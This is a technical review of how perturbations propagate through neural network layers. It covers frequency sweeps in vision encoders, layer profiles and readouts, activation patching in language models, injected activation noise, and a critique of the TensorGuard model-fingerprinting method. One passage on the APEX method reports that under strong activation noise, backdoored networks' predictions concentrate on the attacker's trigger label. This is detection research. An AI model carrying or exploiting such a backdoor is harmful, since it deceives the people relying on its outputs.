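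The sweep also has to cover phase, because the sine and cosine at each frequency are perpendicular directions and a layer may be sensitive to only one of them. *ResVision* (2026) measured the effect of phase in a vision encoder that begins by projecting image patches to vectors. Shifting a square-wave grating by half a period, which swaps the light and dark stripes, changed the projected vectors by a cosine distance of 1.42 at two cycles per 32 pixels and 1.63 at four. At the encoder's output, the distances were only 0.069 and 0.047.

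The case for single sinusoids is also weaker for vision transformers. Their first step typically applies the same projection to each patch, which makes it a convolution that moves one patch at a time. With 16-pixel patches, v₁ can combine up to 256 frequencies under Tsuzuku and Sato's result for filters that skip pixels. A sweep over single sinusoids could then miss a very sensitive direction, as the flat heat map in the previous section did.

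Recent work on these models uses sweeps more often to describe their features than to cause errors. *IRIS* (2026) presents frozen vision transformers with gratings at 36 orientations, four phases and five frequencies, for a total of 720 combinations. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025), Cai, Yin and colleagues tested 45 image encoders with Gabor patches on a plain grey background. They varied the wavelength from 120 pixels to about 2 and the contrast from 0.001 to 1, and measured the angle between the features of the patterned image and those of the plain one. The weakest patterns change a pixel by much less than one step on the 0–255 scale, so the researchers modified the encoders to accept unrounded values.

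The sensitivity map for DINOv2, a vision transformer, peaked at intermediate frequencies. The maps for OpenCLIP and SAM-2 were irregular. At contrasts well above the threshold of human vision, the responses of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP depended much less on frequency, so a map made with faint patterns may not hold for strong ones.

When Cai and colleagues placed the Gabor patch on a grating or on noise, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly matched humans, who find the patch harder to detect against a stronger background. A map made on plain grey may therefore overstate how strongly these encoders respond to the same pattern in a textured photograph.

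Mu and colleagues add Gaussian, uniform and checkerboard noise of equal standard deviation to photographs and measure the change in DINOv2's features. They built their method to detect AI-generated images, and they rescale each probe's responses by its own median and spread on real photographs, which puts the three probes on a common scale but removes any difference in their average strength. None of these experiments measures how often Gabor or Perlin noise changes a network's label, so they do not show whether transformers are as easily fooled by such patterns as the convolutional networks of 2018 and 2019 were.

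## How a perturbation's effect changes from layer to layer

A layer profile plots the response to one probe against depth, to show where a network amplifies a perturbation and where it suppresses it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a clean input and record the activations hₗ at every layer.
2. Run it on the perturbed input and record h′ₗ at the same places.
3. At each layer, reduce the difference between the two to a single number.
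4. Repeat over many inputs, and over several draws if the perturbation is random, and average at each layer.

Two clean runs of the same input should give a profile that is zero at every layer. If they don't, something random in the network, such as dropout, is still switched on. A profile averaged over inputs can have a shape that no single input's profile has. If half the inputs show a jump at layer 5 and the other half at layer 10, the averaged profile has two smaller steps.

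### Three readouts of the same run

Suppose the activations and the change a perturbation causes in them both double in length at each layer. Suppose also that the change starts perpendicular to the activations and becomes parallel to them in deeper layers.

| Layer | Length of hₗ | Change across hₗ | Change along hₗ | Absolute change | Relative change | Cosine divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
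| 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 8.0 | 8 | 0.20 | 0 |

The absolute change quadruples, the relative change stays constant, and the cosine divergence falls to zero. All three results are correct, so saying that a network "suppresses" a perturbation means little without specifying the measure.

Residual connections affect these readouts differently. Each residual block computes an update F(hₗ) and adds it to its input, giving hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + F(hₗ). A perturbation therefore passes through at full size even if it does not change the update. The 100-input layer could be such a block. If its output directions are the same as its input directions, the update multiplies the component along v₁ by nine and removes the components along the other 99 directions. The residual connection then adds the original input, so the total gain is ten along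 v₁ and one along the others.

Now suppose the activations have length 50 and a unit perturbation lies in one of the ignored directions. The block adds an update of length 50 at right angles to both, so the activations grow to length 70.7. The absolute change is still 1 because the block has not removed any of the perturbation. But because the activations are longer, the relative change drops from 0.020 to 0.014 and the cosine divergence halves, from 0.0002 to 0.0001.

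Some normalisation layers remove part of a perturbation. Root-mean-square normalisation, common in language models, rescales each vector of d coordinates to length √d before applying any learned weights. This removes a change along hₗ, so at layer 3 in the table the normalised clean and perturbed vectors would be identical. Once both vectors have the same length, the cosine divergence is exactly half the square of the relative change, so the two readouts carry the same information. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, which removes any uniform shift. Batch normalisation in a trained network only rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, so it does not remove these changes.

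Many language models normalise only the copy of hₗ that goes into the update, not the running sum itself. Their layer-by-layer profiles therefore depend on whether the experimenter records activations before or after normalisation.

*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* addresses the related problem of errors that limited numerical precision introduces inside a transformer. It splits the output error into contributions from attention, layer normalisation and transport along the residual connections. On GPT-2, a predictor that included transport did better than one without it in 17 of 18 runs. Evidently, the size of an error where it arises is not enough to predict its size at the output.

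### Profiles of image classifiers

Gaussian noise faded with depth in VGG-19, while attacks on other classifiers gained much of their strength at a few transitions between layers. *The Shape of Noise* presents a general diagnostic for such effects, the Perturbation Evaluation Framework, which measures a vision model's response to image corruption layer by layer. The patterns of amplification and suppression differed between architectures. The experiments also included injecting perturbations at intermediate layers and using the layer-by-layer profiles to choose how to stabilise a model.

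A late layer may show a low gain under an input perturbation only because earlier layers have removed the directions it is sensitive to. Injecting noise just before that layer would reveal the sensitivity.

Studies disagree about which layers are most vulnerable, partly because they measure vulnerability differently. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2022) compared 93 adversarial examples, obtained from 1,000 ImageNet images, with Gaussian noise that had the same statistical properties. For each layer of VGG-16, they made a heatmap of the image regions that mattered to the prediction and measured the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed heatmaps. The attacks generally changed the heatmaps more than the noise did, and both had larger effects in deeper layers. Under attack, the heatmaps for the first convolutions of blocks 4 and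 5 changed most.

They also counted a layer as compromised when its similarity under attack fell below the median similarity under noise, and put the chance of this at 40%, rising to 80% at twice the perturbation level. Half of the noisy images fall below that median by definition, so a rate of 40% doesn't indicate unusual damage. The 40% rate is also hard to reconcile with their finding that attacks had lower medians than noise in most layers.

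*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) found the greatest disruption in the early and intermediate layers of a spiking ResNet-18, whose units send discrete pulses, for both random noise and fast gradient sign attacks. Its readout was how a unit's firing depends on joint firing among correlated units in the previous layer. The VGG-16 study used a different architecture, dataset and readout, so there is no way to tell which of these differences moved the peak.

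A layer can also be called vulnerable if it destroys information. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* examines an earlier measure based on the smallest perturbation that gives two different inputs identical activations. By that measure, a layer is perfectly robust if it never maps two different inputs to the same output, because later layers could in principle undo its changes. The 100-input layer would count as perfectly robust, despite its gain of 10 along v₁.

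### Replacing pixel noise with changes to text

Chan and colleagues perturb text with random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms, and shuffling within a stretch of tokens. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) swap names and rewrite number formats in 677 grade-school maths problems. These edits don't change the solutions, but the researchers still found Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B fragile.

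The same perturbation rate affects more words when applied to characters than when applied to tokens or whole words. If each character has a 5% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing an error. At a rate of 5%, GPT-2's average negative log-likelihood rose from 3.9 to 6.1 with random characters, 4.8 with random tokens and 4.2 with synonyms. Some of the gap between characters and tokens must come from the number of words affected.

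The readouts can also differ on whether one change is worse than another. At 30%, random tokens and random words altered GPT-2's generated text by almost the same amount (0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the negative log-likelihood was 8.6 for tokens and 7.4 for words.

For attacks on text, random replacement at the same positions serves as the counterpart of a matched-norm control. Chan and colleagues compared the attack and the control with 30% of tokens replaced. GPT-2's negative log-likelihood was 11.0 under the gradient-guided attack and 8.5 under the control, and the attack also changed the hidden states more. The positions and number of edits were the same, so the difference comes from the choice of replacement tokens. Part of it could still be due to perturbation size, since the attack may pick tokens whose vectors lie farther from the originals.

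A layer profile for text also needs a way to compare runs whose tokens no longer line up. One option is to average the hidden states over all tokens before comparing them. This dilutes local changes, because a change to one token in a hundred moves the average by only a hundredth as much. Another option is to compare only the last token, where the model predicts its answer.

Chan and colleagues instead use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole matrices of activations. Let A and A′ hold the clean and perturbed activations, with one row per token and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

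CKA = ‖AᵀA′‖_F² / (‖AᵀA‖_F ‖A′ᵀA′‖_F).

The CKA score is 1 when the matrices are identical or when one is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, so a perturbation that rotated every token's vector in the same way would not change the profile. A few coordinates with very high variance can dominate the score, so the researchers removed the five with the highest variance. In GPT-2, character errors and typos gave the lowest similarity, while shuffling left it comparatively high. But CKA compares the matrices row by row, so the low scores for misspelled text partly reflect misaligned tokens.

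Adding noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, does not change the number of tokens, so it avoids the problem of aligning tokens. The noise can also be very faint, whereas replacing a token always causes a jump. For example, two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 are 1.41 apart. Lowering the error rate makes such jumps rarer but not smaller. A profile made with faint embedding noise may therefore differ from one made with typos, even in the same model.

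### Two profile shapes in language models

Labiosa and colleagues measured profiles for six perturbations of maths problems in five language models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, again using the cosine divergence of the averaged hidden states at each layer. Typos and character-recognition errors affected 5% of characters, while spacing changes, case changes and speech-like misspellings affected 10%. Homophones ("there" for "their") replaced 20% of words.

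The profiles had two shapes. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence was large at the start and partly subsided. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began small and built up towards the output. To summarise the shape, Labiosa and colleagues define recovery as the share of the initial divergence that has gone by the final layer:

| Perturbation | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
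|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Character-recognition errors | 60.0% | 35.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Spacing | 43.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Case | 47.5% | 36.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Speech-like misspellings | 34.5% | 21.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Homophones | 56.5% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% | 39.8% |

Recovery is 21–60% in the first two models and about 0–5% in the other three, except for homophones. The near-zero values are odd, because the formula gives a negative number whenever divergence grows; a rise in divergence from 0.01 to 0.05, for example, would give −400%. The researchers may have set negative values to zero for each problem before averaging, but the paper does not explain this.

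Homophones seem to produce an entirely different profile, but they fit the pattern when the late layers are compared with the early ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average divergence in the deepest third was 2.24 times that in the shallowest third for homophones, and 2.40 to 3.49 times for the other perturbations. A divergence that drops sharply after the first layer and then rises part of the way back could produce both results. Suppose it starts at 0.10, stays at 0.02 for the rest of a ten-layer early third, and is 0.06 throughout the late third. Recovery is then 40% and the late-to-early ratio is 2.1. The profile therefore depends on the type of perturbation as well as the model, although homophones are also the only perturbation set by a rate per word.

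The perturbations' effect grew more towards the output in larger models. Averaged over the six perturbations, the late-to-early ratio was 1.59 in Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 with 7 billion and 4.10 with 14 billion. In Llama, it was 2.08 with 1 billion parameters and 5.29 with 8 billion. The ratio rose with model size for every perturbation in both families. The ratios are large partly because they compare cosine divergences, which grow roughly with the square of the angle. A ratio of 4.10 means the angle about doubled, and a ratio of 1.59 means it grew by about a quarter.

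The profiles of Phi-3.5 and Mistral each kept nearly the same shape across maths problems and two other sets of test questions, with correlations above 0.95. This is weak evidence for Mistral, because its divergence rises gradually with depth and any two steadily rising curves correlate strongly. It is more persuasive that the difference in shape between the two models' profiles reappeared with three kinds of typo that the main analysis had not used.

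### Restoring the clean activations

A large divergence at a layer does not prove that the layer causes the wrong answer. Activation patching tests whether it does. The experimenter runs the model on corrupted text, replaces one layer's activations with those from the clean run, and checks whether the correct answer returns.

Labiosa and colleagues applied patching to problems that each model solved on clean text but failed on corrupted text. They also patched all layers at once to find the highest recovery the method could achieve, which was 100% for Phi-3.5 and 90% for Llama-3-8B. The other three models fell below their 80% threshold, and they treat those results as exploratory. Restoring early layers worked best, with a peak at layers 1–8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3-8B.

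Across layers, divergence and patching success were strongly anti-correlated in Phi-3.5 (−0.88), Mistral (−0.75) and Llama-3-8B (−0.72), so restoring the most disturbed layers in these models tended to help least. The correlation was +0.39 in Gemma and +0.03 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The p-values the researchers report for these correlations, below 0.001 for both models, overstate their certainty. Neighbouring layers have similar values, and the researchers estimate that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only 3 to 5 independent points. With five independent points, even a perfect rank correlation in either direction would have a 1 in 60 probability (about 0.017) of occurring by chance.

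The result for Phi-3.5 is also hard to reconcile with its profile. If its divergence and its patching success were both highest in the early layers, the correlation should be positive. The findings seem consistent only if the initial spike lasts a layer or two and the divergence then rises again, which would not be visible in the recovery figure.

The method may favour early layers. If a patch restores every token at one layer, all later layers compute as they did in the clean run. But as the model writes out its solution, it also attends to stored information from the layers before the patch, which still comes from the corrupted text. A patch at layer 2 leaves far less of this corrupted information than a patch at layer 30. In Qwen2.5-14B, which passed the threshold, patching recovered an average of 73% of failed problems in the first third of the layers, 71% in the middle third and 42%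 in the last third. In the last layer the figure was 26%, barely above the 20.5% for random patches.

Patching also needs tokens that line up, so Chan and colleagues used it only for random tokens and shuffling. They restored single attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, in GPT-2. Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to helped most. The rank correlation between this copying tendency and recovery of the negative log-likelihood was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling, after controlling for the head's layer and the size of its weights.

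A layer where patching succeeds is not necessarily a good place for a permanent repair. Labiosa and colleagues placed small trainable add-ons at different depths, each covering four or five adjacent layers. On the three models with usable results, add-ons in the deepest layers changed accuracy by between +0.2 and +1.1 percentage points, while those at the worst positions lowered it by 5.3 to 7.8 points. Patching inserts exactly the right activations for one input, whereas an add-on alters the activations for every input, including clean ones, and changes made in early layers pass through more layers afterward.

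The researchers conclude that the layers their diagnostics identify are the worst places for an add-on. The patching results support this only loosely. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1–8, but add-ons at layers 0–4 and 5–9 lowered performance by only 1.4 and 0.9 points, compared with 5.3 points at layers 10–14.

### Why equal gain can have unequal effects

A perturbation's gain also leaves out how far it turns. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, separate the two for a stretch of layers in a residual network. If the difference between the two runs is δₐ on entry and δ_b on exit, then

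δ_b = (1 + q)δₐ + r, with r perpendicular to δₐ.

Here q measures how much the layers lengthen or shorten the original difference, and r is the part that they add at right angles to it. With ρ = ‖r‖/‖δₐ‖, Pythagoras' theorem gives

gain² = (1 + q)² + ρ².

For a perturbation at 45 degrees to v₁ in the 100-input layer, again with matching input and output directions, q and ρ are both 4.5. The gain is √(5.5² + 4.5²), or 7.1, as before. Reversing r while keeping everything else fixed leaves the gain at 7.1 but reduces the response along v₁ from 7.1 to 0.71. If the network's answer depends only on that response, the original change has ten times the effect of the reversed one, even though their gains are identical.

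Hu and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by rewriting multiple-choice questions in six ways. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 193 of their 2,394 rewrites wrong. They predicted such failures from the model's margin on the original question, how far the rewrite's activations differed from the original's on entering a chosen stretch of layers, and how much that difference grew or shrank across those layers. The predictor gave a rewrite the model got wrong a higher risk score than one it got right 95% of the time for Qwen and 91% of the time for Gemma 4 31B, even on new questions and a new type of rewrite. The researchers chose the layers using the same question set, which probably makes these results look somewhat better than they should.

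Gain was a useful predictor, but direction had a separate effect. On a separate set of reading questions, Hu and colleagues moved the output of one attention layer in Qwen back towards its value in the clean run. This repaired 13 of 27 failures, while moving it in 108 random directions repaired none. When they rotated the order of the answer options, 28 of the 32 rewrites that caused failures did so in only one of the four orders, and none did so in all four. The harmful direction therefore depends on the whole prompt, and a direction found with one prompt may be useless for diagnosing another.

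### Perturbing the activations directly

Earlier layers transform an input perturbation before it reaches a deep layer. *APEX* avoids this by adding Gaussian noise directly to the activations, with the input and weights held fixed. Each layer then outputs φ(zₗ) + σξₗ, where φ is the activation function, zₗ is its input, and ξₗ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise.

An input perturbation can change a layer's activations only in certain directions. For a small perturbation δ, the change at layer l is approximately Jₗδ, where Jₗ is the Jacobian of the layer's activations with respect to the input, so the change is a linear combination of the columns of Jₗ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, while the first layer of the usual CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 65,536 activations. Small input changes can therefore move those activations only within a subspace of at most 3,072 dimensions.

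Even when input noise can reach every direction at a later layer, it is stronger in some directions than in others. About half of the mean squared response of the 100-input layer lies along a single output direction. Suppose the next layer has the same singular values and is most sensitive to that direction. Noise from the first layer then has a root-mean-square gain of 7.1 in the second, whereas fresh Gaussian noise injected between the two layers has a gain of 1.41. If the second layer's most sensitive direction is instead perpendicular to that one, the gain for noise from the first layer is only 1.22. Input noise therefore measures how a layer responds to perturbations shaped by the layers before it, while injected noise measures the layer on its own.

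*APEX* modified CIFAR-10 by removing all the images of one class and giving its label to half the images of another, so that two labels described the same kind of picture. As activation noise increased, predictions moved steadily from one of these labels to the other. Noise on the input or the weights produced no such consistent shift.

They also define an image's escape noise as the smallest σ at which the network gives its original label in no more than half the runs. With activation noise, average escape noise fell steadily as the share of random labels in ResNet-18's training data rose, but input and weight noise showed no consistent trend. Low escape noise under activation noise also identified unusual images that networks tend to memorise, though input noise showed similar trends.

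Very large noise overwhelms the image because the noise's contribution to the activations grows in proportion to σ, while the part that depends on the image stays bounded. The predicted labels then reflect the network's own bias. In networks with a backdoor, which an attacker has trained to give a chosen label whenever a hidden trigger appears, predictions concentrated on that label even without the trigger.

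*APEX* adds noise at every layer at once, so its results describe the whole network rather than individual layers. Noise with the same σ is also a larger relative disturbance in layers with small activations. Comparing layers requires injecting noise into one layer at a time and scaling it to that layer's activations, as Arora and colleagues did in VGG-19.

*Pre-PEFT Probing* (2026) injects noise into separate parts of the vision encoders in two multimodal models, InternVL2-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and measures the loss of accuracy on visual questions. Sensitivity did not rise or fall steadily with depth in either model. In InternVL2-1B, testing single layers revealed several fragile middle layers next to much less fragile ones, a difference that averaging over blocks of eight layers had hidden. Small trained add-ons worked best in early and late layers, which broadly overlapped with the layers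 most robust to noise. Injected noise therefore gave some guidance on where to adapt these encoders, which patching had failed to do for language models. However, the add-ons were not meant to repair the effects of corrupted input.

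## Why some probes score every layer almost the same

If a probe gives nearly the same score at every layer, the layers may be equally sensitive, or the probe may be unable to distinguish them. Wu and colleagues obtained a set of near-uniform scores when they tested several perturbation families on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta.

They ran the test to choose a perturbation for TensorGuard, their tool for tracing a modified model back to its base model. TensorGuard feeds perturbed inputs to a model's weight matrices and condenses the resulting weight gradients into a short list of numbers called a fingerprint. *AdaptPrint* (2026) still lists TensorGuard among the methods that identify language models from their internal parameters.

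The test covered six kinds of matrix: the query, key, value and output projections in the attention part of a block, and the up-projection and down-projection in the feed-forward part. The up-projection expands each token's vector, and the down-projection shrinks it again. The score for each matrix was the Frobenius norm of its weight gradient, averaged over 30 runs.

Adversarial, structured, Gaussian, low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations all gave nearly the same scores, 1.76–1.77 for down-projections and about 0.88 for every other matrix. Perturbations labelled "random" gave more varied scores, both for down-projections, which ranged from 1.66 to 1.93, and for other matrices. Wu and colleagues conclude that random perturbations are best at exposing differences between layers. They attribute the down-projections' high scores to information bottlenecks, which they say amplify the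 gradient by reducing the number of dimensions.

### How the weights cancel

The formulas in the paper suggest a simpler explanation. For a matrix W with input x, the weight-gradient norm is ‖g‖ times ‖x‖, where g is the gradient of the loss, ‖Wx‖, with respect to the output Wx. The gradient of a vector's length is the vector divided by its length, so g = Wx/‖Wx‖, which always has length 1. Therefore

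∂L/∂W = (Wx/‖Wx‖) xᵀ, and ‖∂L/∂W‖_F = 1 · ‖x‖ = ‖x‖.

The weights have cancelled. The score is the length of the perturbed input, whatever the matrix does to that input. (The direction of the gradient still depends on the weights, but the norm discards it.)

In the 100-input layer, an input of length 10 along v₂ gives an output of length 10. Adding a unit perturbation along v₁ raises the output length to 14.1, while adding one along v₃ raises it only to 10.05. The weight-gradient norm is 10.05 in both cases. An attack could therefore change the output greatly without changing this score any more than harmless noise would.

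The formula also predicts the two levels. According to a configuration file for the model on Hugging Face, the vectors that pass between blocks have 2,048 coordinates and those inside the feed-forward part have 8,192. Down-projections therefore take 8,192 inputs, and the other five kinds of matrix take 2,048. If the coordinates have the same typical size everywhere, the input vectors to the down-projections are √(8,192/2,048) = 2 times as long as the others. The reported ratio is also 2 (1.76/0.88).

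The bottleneck explanation fits the key and value projections in the same file less well. The model has 32 query heads but only 8 key and value heads, each with 64 coordinates, so these projections reduce 2,048 inputs to 512 outputs. They score 0.88, even though the down-projections have the same four-to-one reduction.

A score that measured the size of the response should show a different pattern. Altinses and Schwung (2026), in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, consider a matrix with M outputs whose weights are independent, with mean zero and variance s². They prove that its mean squared response to a fixed perturbation δ is

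M s² ‖δ‖².

The up-projection has 8,192 outputs and the key projection has 512. If their weights had equal variance, the up-projection's response to the same perturbation would typically be four times as long as the key projection's. Trained weights are not independent draws, and their variance differs between matrices, but these differences are very unlikely to bring all of the responses to 0.88.

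This explanation is derived from the stated method, but Wu and colleagues do not give it. It assumes that each matrix receives a single input vector, as their equations specify. With several vectors at once, the weights cancel only approximately, and only if the vectors are nearly perpendicular and similar in length. The code might also differ from the equations. It is in security-pride's public *TensorGuard* repository, which has separate scripts for extracting fingerprints and analysing layer sensitivity.

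The test may have used artificial inputs rather than the model's own activations, since the coordinates are equal in size. In a running model, the input to a down-projection is a product of two feed-forward signals, while the input to a query projection has just passed through a normalisation layer. These two kinds of input would be unlikely to have coordinates of the same typical size throughout the network.

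Frequency has little meaning for a language model's hidden vectors, because their coordinates can be reordered, and the weights reordered to match, without changing what the model computes. Such a reordering can scramble a slow sinusoid. Low-frequency, high-frequency and Gaussian perturbations of equal norm might therefore produce similar responses even with a better readout.

### What the "random" perturbations changed

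It is unclear what Wu and colleagues mean by "random". Their list of perturbations for the layer comparison includes "random Gaussian noise", but their results report Gaussian noise separately, as one of the five types with uniform scores. Their description of TensorGuard instead says that each layer receives a strategy drawn at random from five. The repository also lists those five types and no sixth. ("Structured" has two meanings as well: smoothing in the description of the tool and a sinusoid in the comparison.)

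Neither meaning of "random" explains the spread. Gaussian noise gave uniform scores when tested as its own strategy. If all five strategies score a down-projection at 1.76–1.77, a random mixture of them at the same strengths should also average 1.76–1.77. The random condition must have differed in some other way, and according to the formula, only the length of the input can affect the score.

The random scores lie between 6% below and 9% above the uniform ones, which is too wide a range to come from sampling variation at a fixed noise level. The length of a Gaussian vector with 8,192 coordinates has a standard deviation of about 0.8% of its mean, which falls to 0.14% when averaged over 30 runs. If the input's length varied by about 23% from run to run, the averages for the model's 16 down-projections would typically span about as wide a range as the reported one. Choosing the noise strength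 at random could cause this much variation. It would also be consistent with the gap between down-projections and attention matrices, which Wu and colleagues put at about 1.7 times under random perturbation and 2 times under the others.

A wider spread helps to distinguish layers only if the same layers score high again with different noise. Wu and colleagues fix their random seeds so that every model receives the same noise sequence. This makes the results reproducible, but it can also make a chance effect of the noise look like a property of the model. If the fixed seed happens to give the seventh matrix a long input, that matrix will score high in every run, and perhaps in every model with the same layout.

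The scaling of the scores is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues say they standardised the scores within each model as z-scores, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A complete set of z-scores averages zero, so some must be negative, but all the scores they quote are positive. Subtracting the mean would also usually have changed the ratio of 2. The published values are more likely to be gradient norms, possibly divided by a constant.

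### Why 94% accuracy does not settle the question

TensorGuard assigned 47 of 50 modified models to the right base model, an accuracy of 94%. Many of the 16 features in its fingerprint can identify a model from its dimensions alone, so a score that ignores the weights might also achieve high accuracy.

One feature is the total number of parameters, which was 1,235,814,400 for Llama-3.2-1B. A fine-tuned model normally has the same number as its base. Another feature, labelled as the number of layers, is 10 in the published example. The model has 16 layers, so this feature may instead count the matrices that TensorGuard sampled.

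The gradient features in the same example also reflect matrix dimensions. The average gradient norm was 48.1 for attention matrices and 47.8 for the embedding matrix. The embedding matrix has 128,256 rows, one per vocabulary token, and no attention matrix has more than 2,048, but both types have an input width of 2,048. Both norms are about 1.06 times √2,048 (45.3), which is consistent with inputs whose coordinates are typically about 1.06 in size.

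The standard deviation of the gradient entries adds little because it encodes the size of the matrix a second time. When the mean of the entries is close to zero, their standard deviation equals the gradient norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. For the embedding matrix, this gives 47.8/√(128,256 × 2,048), or about 0.0029, which matches the reported value.

The remaining statistics could carry information about the weights, since the gradient's direction depends on the weights. One is excess kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur and is zero for a bell curve. In the example it is 6.46. If the coordinates of the input and output were independent Gaussian numbers, each gradient entry would be the product of two such numbers, and the entries would have an excess kurtosis of 6. Most of the 6.46 could therefore arise without any structure from training.

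One of the three errors fits this explanation. TensorGuard assigned a version of Gemma-3-4B to Llama-3.2-3B, and the word "novision" in the version's name suggests that someone had removed the image-processing component, which would reduce the parameter count. The other two errors are harder to explain this way. In one of them, TensorGuard assigned a variant of Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.2-1B, although fine-tuning alone would not bring their parameter counts closer. Wu and colleagues attribute all three errors to extensive fine-tuning.

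They also started the clustering algorithm from the fingerprints of the eight base models. When started from random points instead, it reached only 54% accuracy, so much of the accuracy depends on knowing the candidates in advance. They do not report accuracy for fingerprints that use only one perturbation type, or for fingerprints that leave out the parameter count. Testing the parameter count and matrix shapes alone would show how much the gradients contribute.

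Models with identical shapes but independent training would be a harder test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge difficulty with structurally similar models. They found very similar fingerprints for a small Gemma model and a small Llama model, even though different companies had trained them on different data.

### When noise averages away the difference

A readout that depends on the weights can still score every layer almost the same. Under Gaussian noise, the root-mean-square gain depends only on the weight matrix's Frobenius norm and the number of inputs, so layers with very different singular values can get the same score. The table compares four layers, each with 100 inputs and 100 outputs.

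| Singular values | Gain for Gaussian noise | Largest gain | Weight-gradient norm, unit input |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of 10, ninety-nine of 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 1 |
| one hundred of 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| one of 14.1, ninety-nine of 0 | 1.41 | 14.1 | 1 |
| one of 20, ninety-nine of 2 | 2.82 | 20 | 1 |

The top row is the running example. Gaussian noise does not distinguish it from the next two layers, but does distinguish it from the last one, whose weights are all twice as large. The weight-gradient norm does not distinguish between any of these layers.

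An adversarial search for the largest response at each layer tests directly for this kind of averaging, and it would separate all four layers in the table. Checking the spread of gains between noise draws takes less computation and needs no gradients. That spread already distinguished the running example from the uniform layer. The layer with a single non-zero singular value also stands out, with a median gain of only 0.95.

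It can also help to compare the noise with the signal. The layer cushion that Arora and colleagues measured in VGG-19 is the smallest value, over the training images, of

‖Wx‖ / (‖W‖_F ‖x‖),

where x is the layer's input for an image. If every image sends a signal along v₁, the running example has a cushion of 10/14.1, or 0.71. The uniform layer has a cushion of 0.10 for any signal. If the signals lay along the other singular directions instead, the running example's cushion would be only 0.07, so this test has to use realistic inputs.

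### Normalisation can hide differences in scale

Suppose one layer produces a 100-dimensional activation vector of length 50 and a noise response of length 1.41. A second layer has the same weights multiplied by five, so its activation vector has length 250 and its response has length 7.1. Root-mean-square normalisation rescales both activation vectors to length √100 = 10. If the response is roughly perpendicular to the activations, it shrinks to about 0.28 in both cases, so the probe gives both layers the same score.

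Recording the same run before and after normalisation shows whether normalisation made the layers' scores similar. If the layers differ before it and match after it, they differ mainly in overall scale. The flat profile may then be the right one to report, because that scale does not affect a block that receives only normalised activations. The profile would mislead a reader who wants the absolute size of a disturbance on the residual path, which bypasses normalisation.

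Normalisation would also flatten the weight-gradient score if one measured it on a real model's activations. In Llama, the query, key, value and up-projections take their inputs directly from a normalisation layer, which scales every vector to length √2,048 before applying its learned weights. With ‖Wx‖ as the loss, these scores would therefore differ only because of the normalisation layers' learned weights, not because of the matrices being scored.

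### Perturbations that are too small or too large

Rounding may erase a very small perturbation. Many language models use bfloat16, a number format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Adding 0.001 to 1 in this format gives 1. If rounding removes the perturbation from every coordinate, the response is zero at every layer.

A perturbation slightly above that limit can produce differences that are mostly rounding error. One check is to halve the perturbation. While the linear approximation holds, the response should also halve, but rounding error will not shrink so regularly. Repeating the run in 32-bit precision is another check.

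Because the weight-gradient norm is computed without subtracting the clean run, it approaches its clean value rather than zero as the perturbation shrinks. If noise has 10% of the input's length and is roughly perpendicular to it, the norm rises by only about 0.5%, so the profile across layers is almost the same with noise as without it. Running the probe with no perturbation makes this problem easy to see.

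At the other extreme, a large perturbation can push every layer to the readout's ceiling. Once the perturbed activations are unrelated to the clean ones, a larger perturbation changes the score little. Comparing two unrelated clean inputs gives an estimate of each layer's ceiling. In theory, unrelated vectors have a cosine divergence of about 1, but hidden states often share a large common component, which lowers the ceiling. If every layer scores close to its estimated ceiling, the profile probably reflects the ceiling, and the same probe may reveal differences between layers at a tenth of the norm.

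### Layers that really are alike

Some networks should have similar scores at every layer. Designers often choose the variance of a network's initial random weights so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. For a linear layer with M outputs and a weight variance of 1/M, Altinses and Schwung's formula gives a root-mean-square gain of 1. This applies to any perturbation chosen without reference to the weights, so Gaussian noise, a sinusoid and a single altered coordinate all produce the same typical response. The formula for convolutions is similar, but it weights each altered input by the number of outputs that input reaches.

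Altinses and Schwung note that their analysis applies mainly to networks at initialisation. Training changes how noise propagates. When Arora and colleagues injected noise into a trained VGG-19, it faded with depth. A flat profile is therefore more surprising in a trained network than in an untrained one.

The formula doesn't cover adversarial perturbations, because they depend on the weights. For a wide, square layer of Gaussian weights with the same variance, random-matrix theory gives a largest gain of about 2. If each layer is measured separately, an attack would therefore have a gain of about 2 at every layer, compared with 1 for noise. Across ten linear layers of this kind, the typical gain for noise is still 1, but the largest gain from the input rises to about 5.3.

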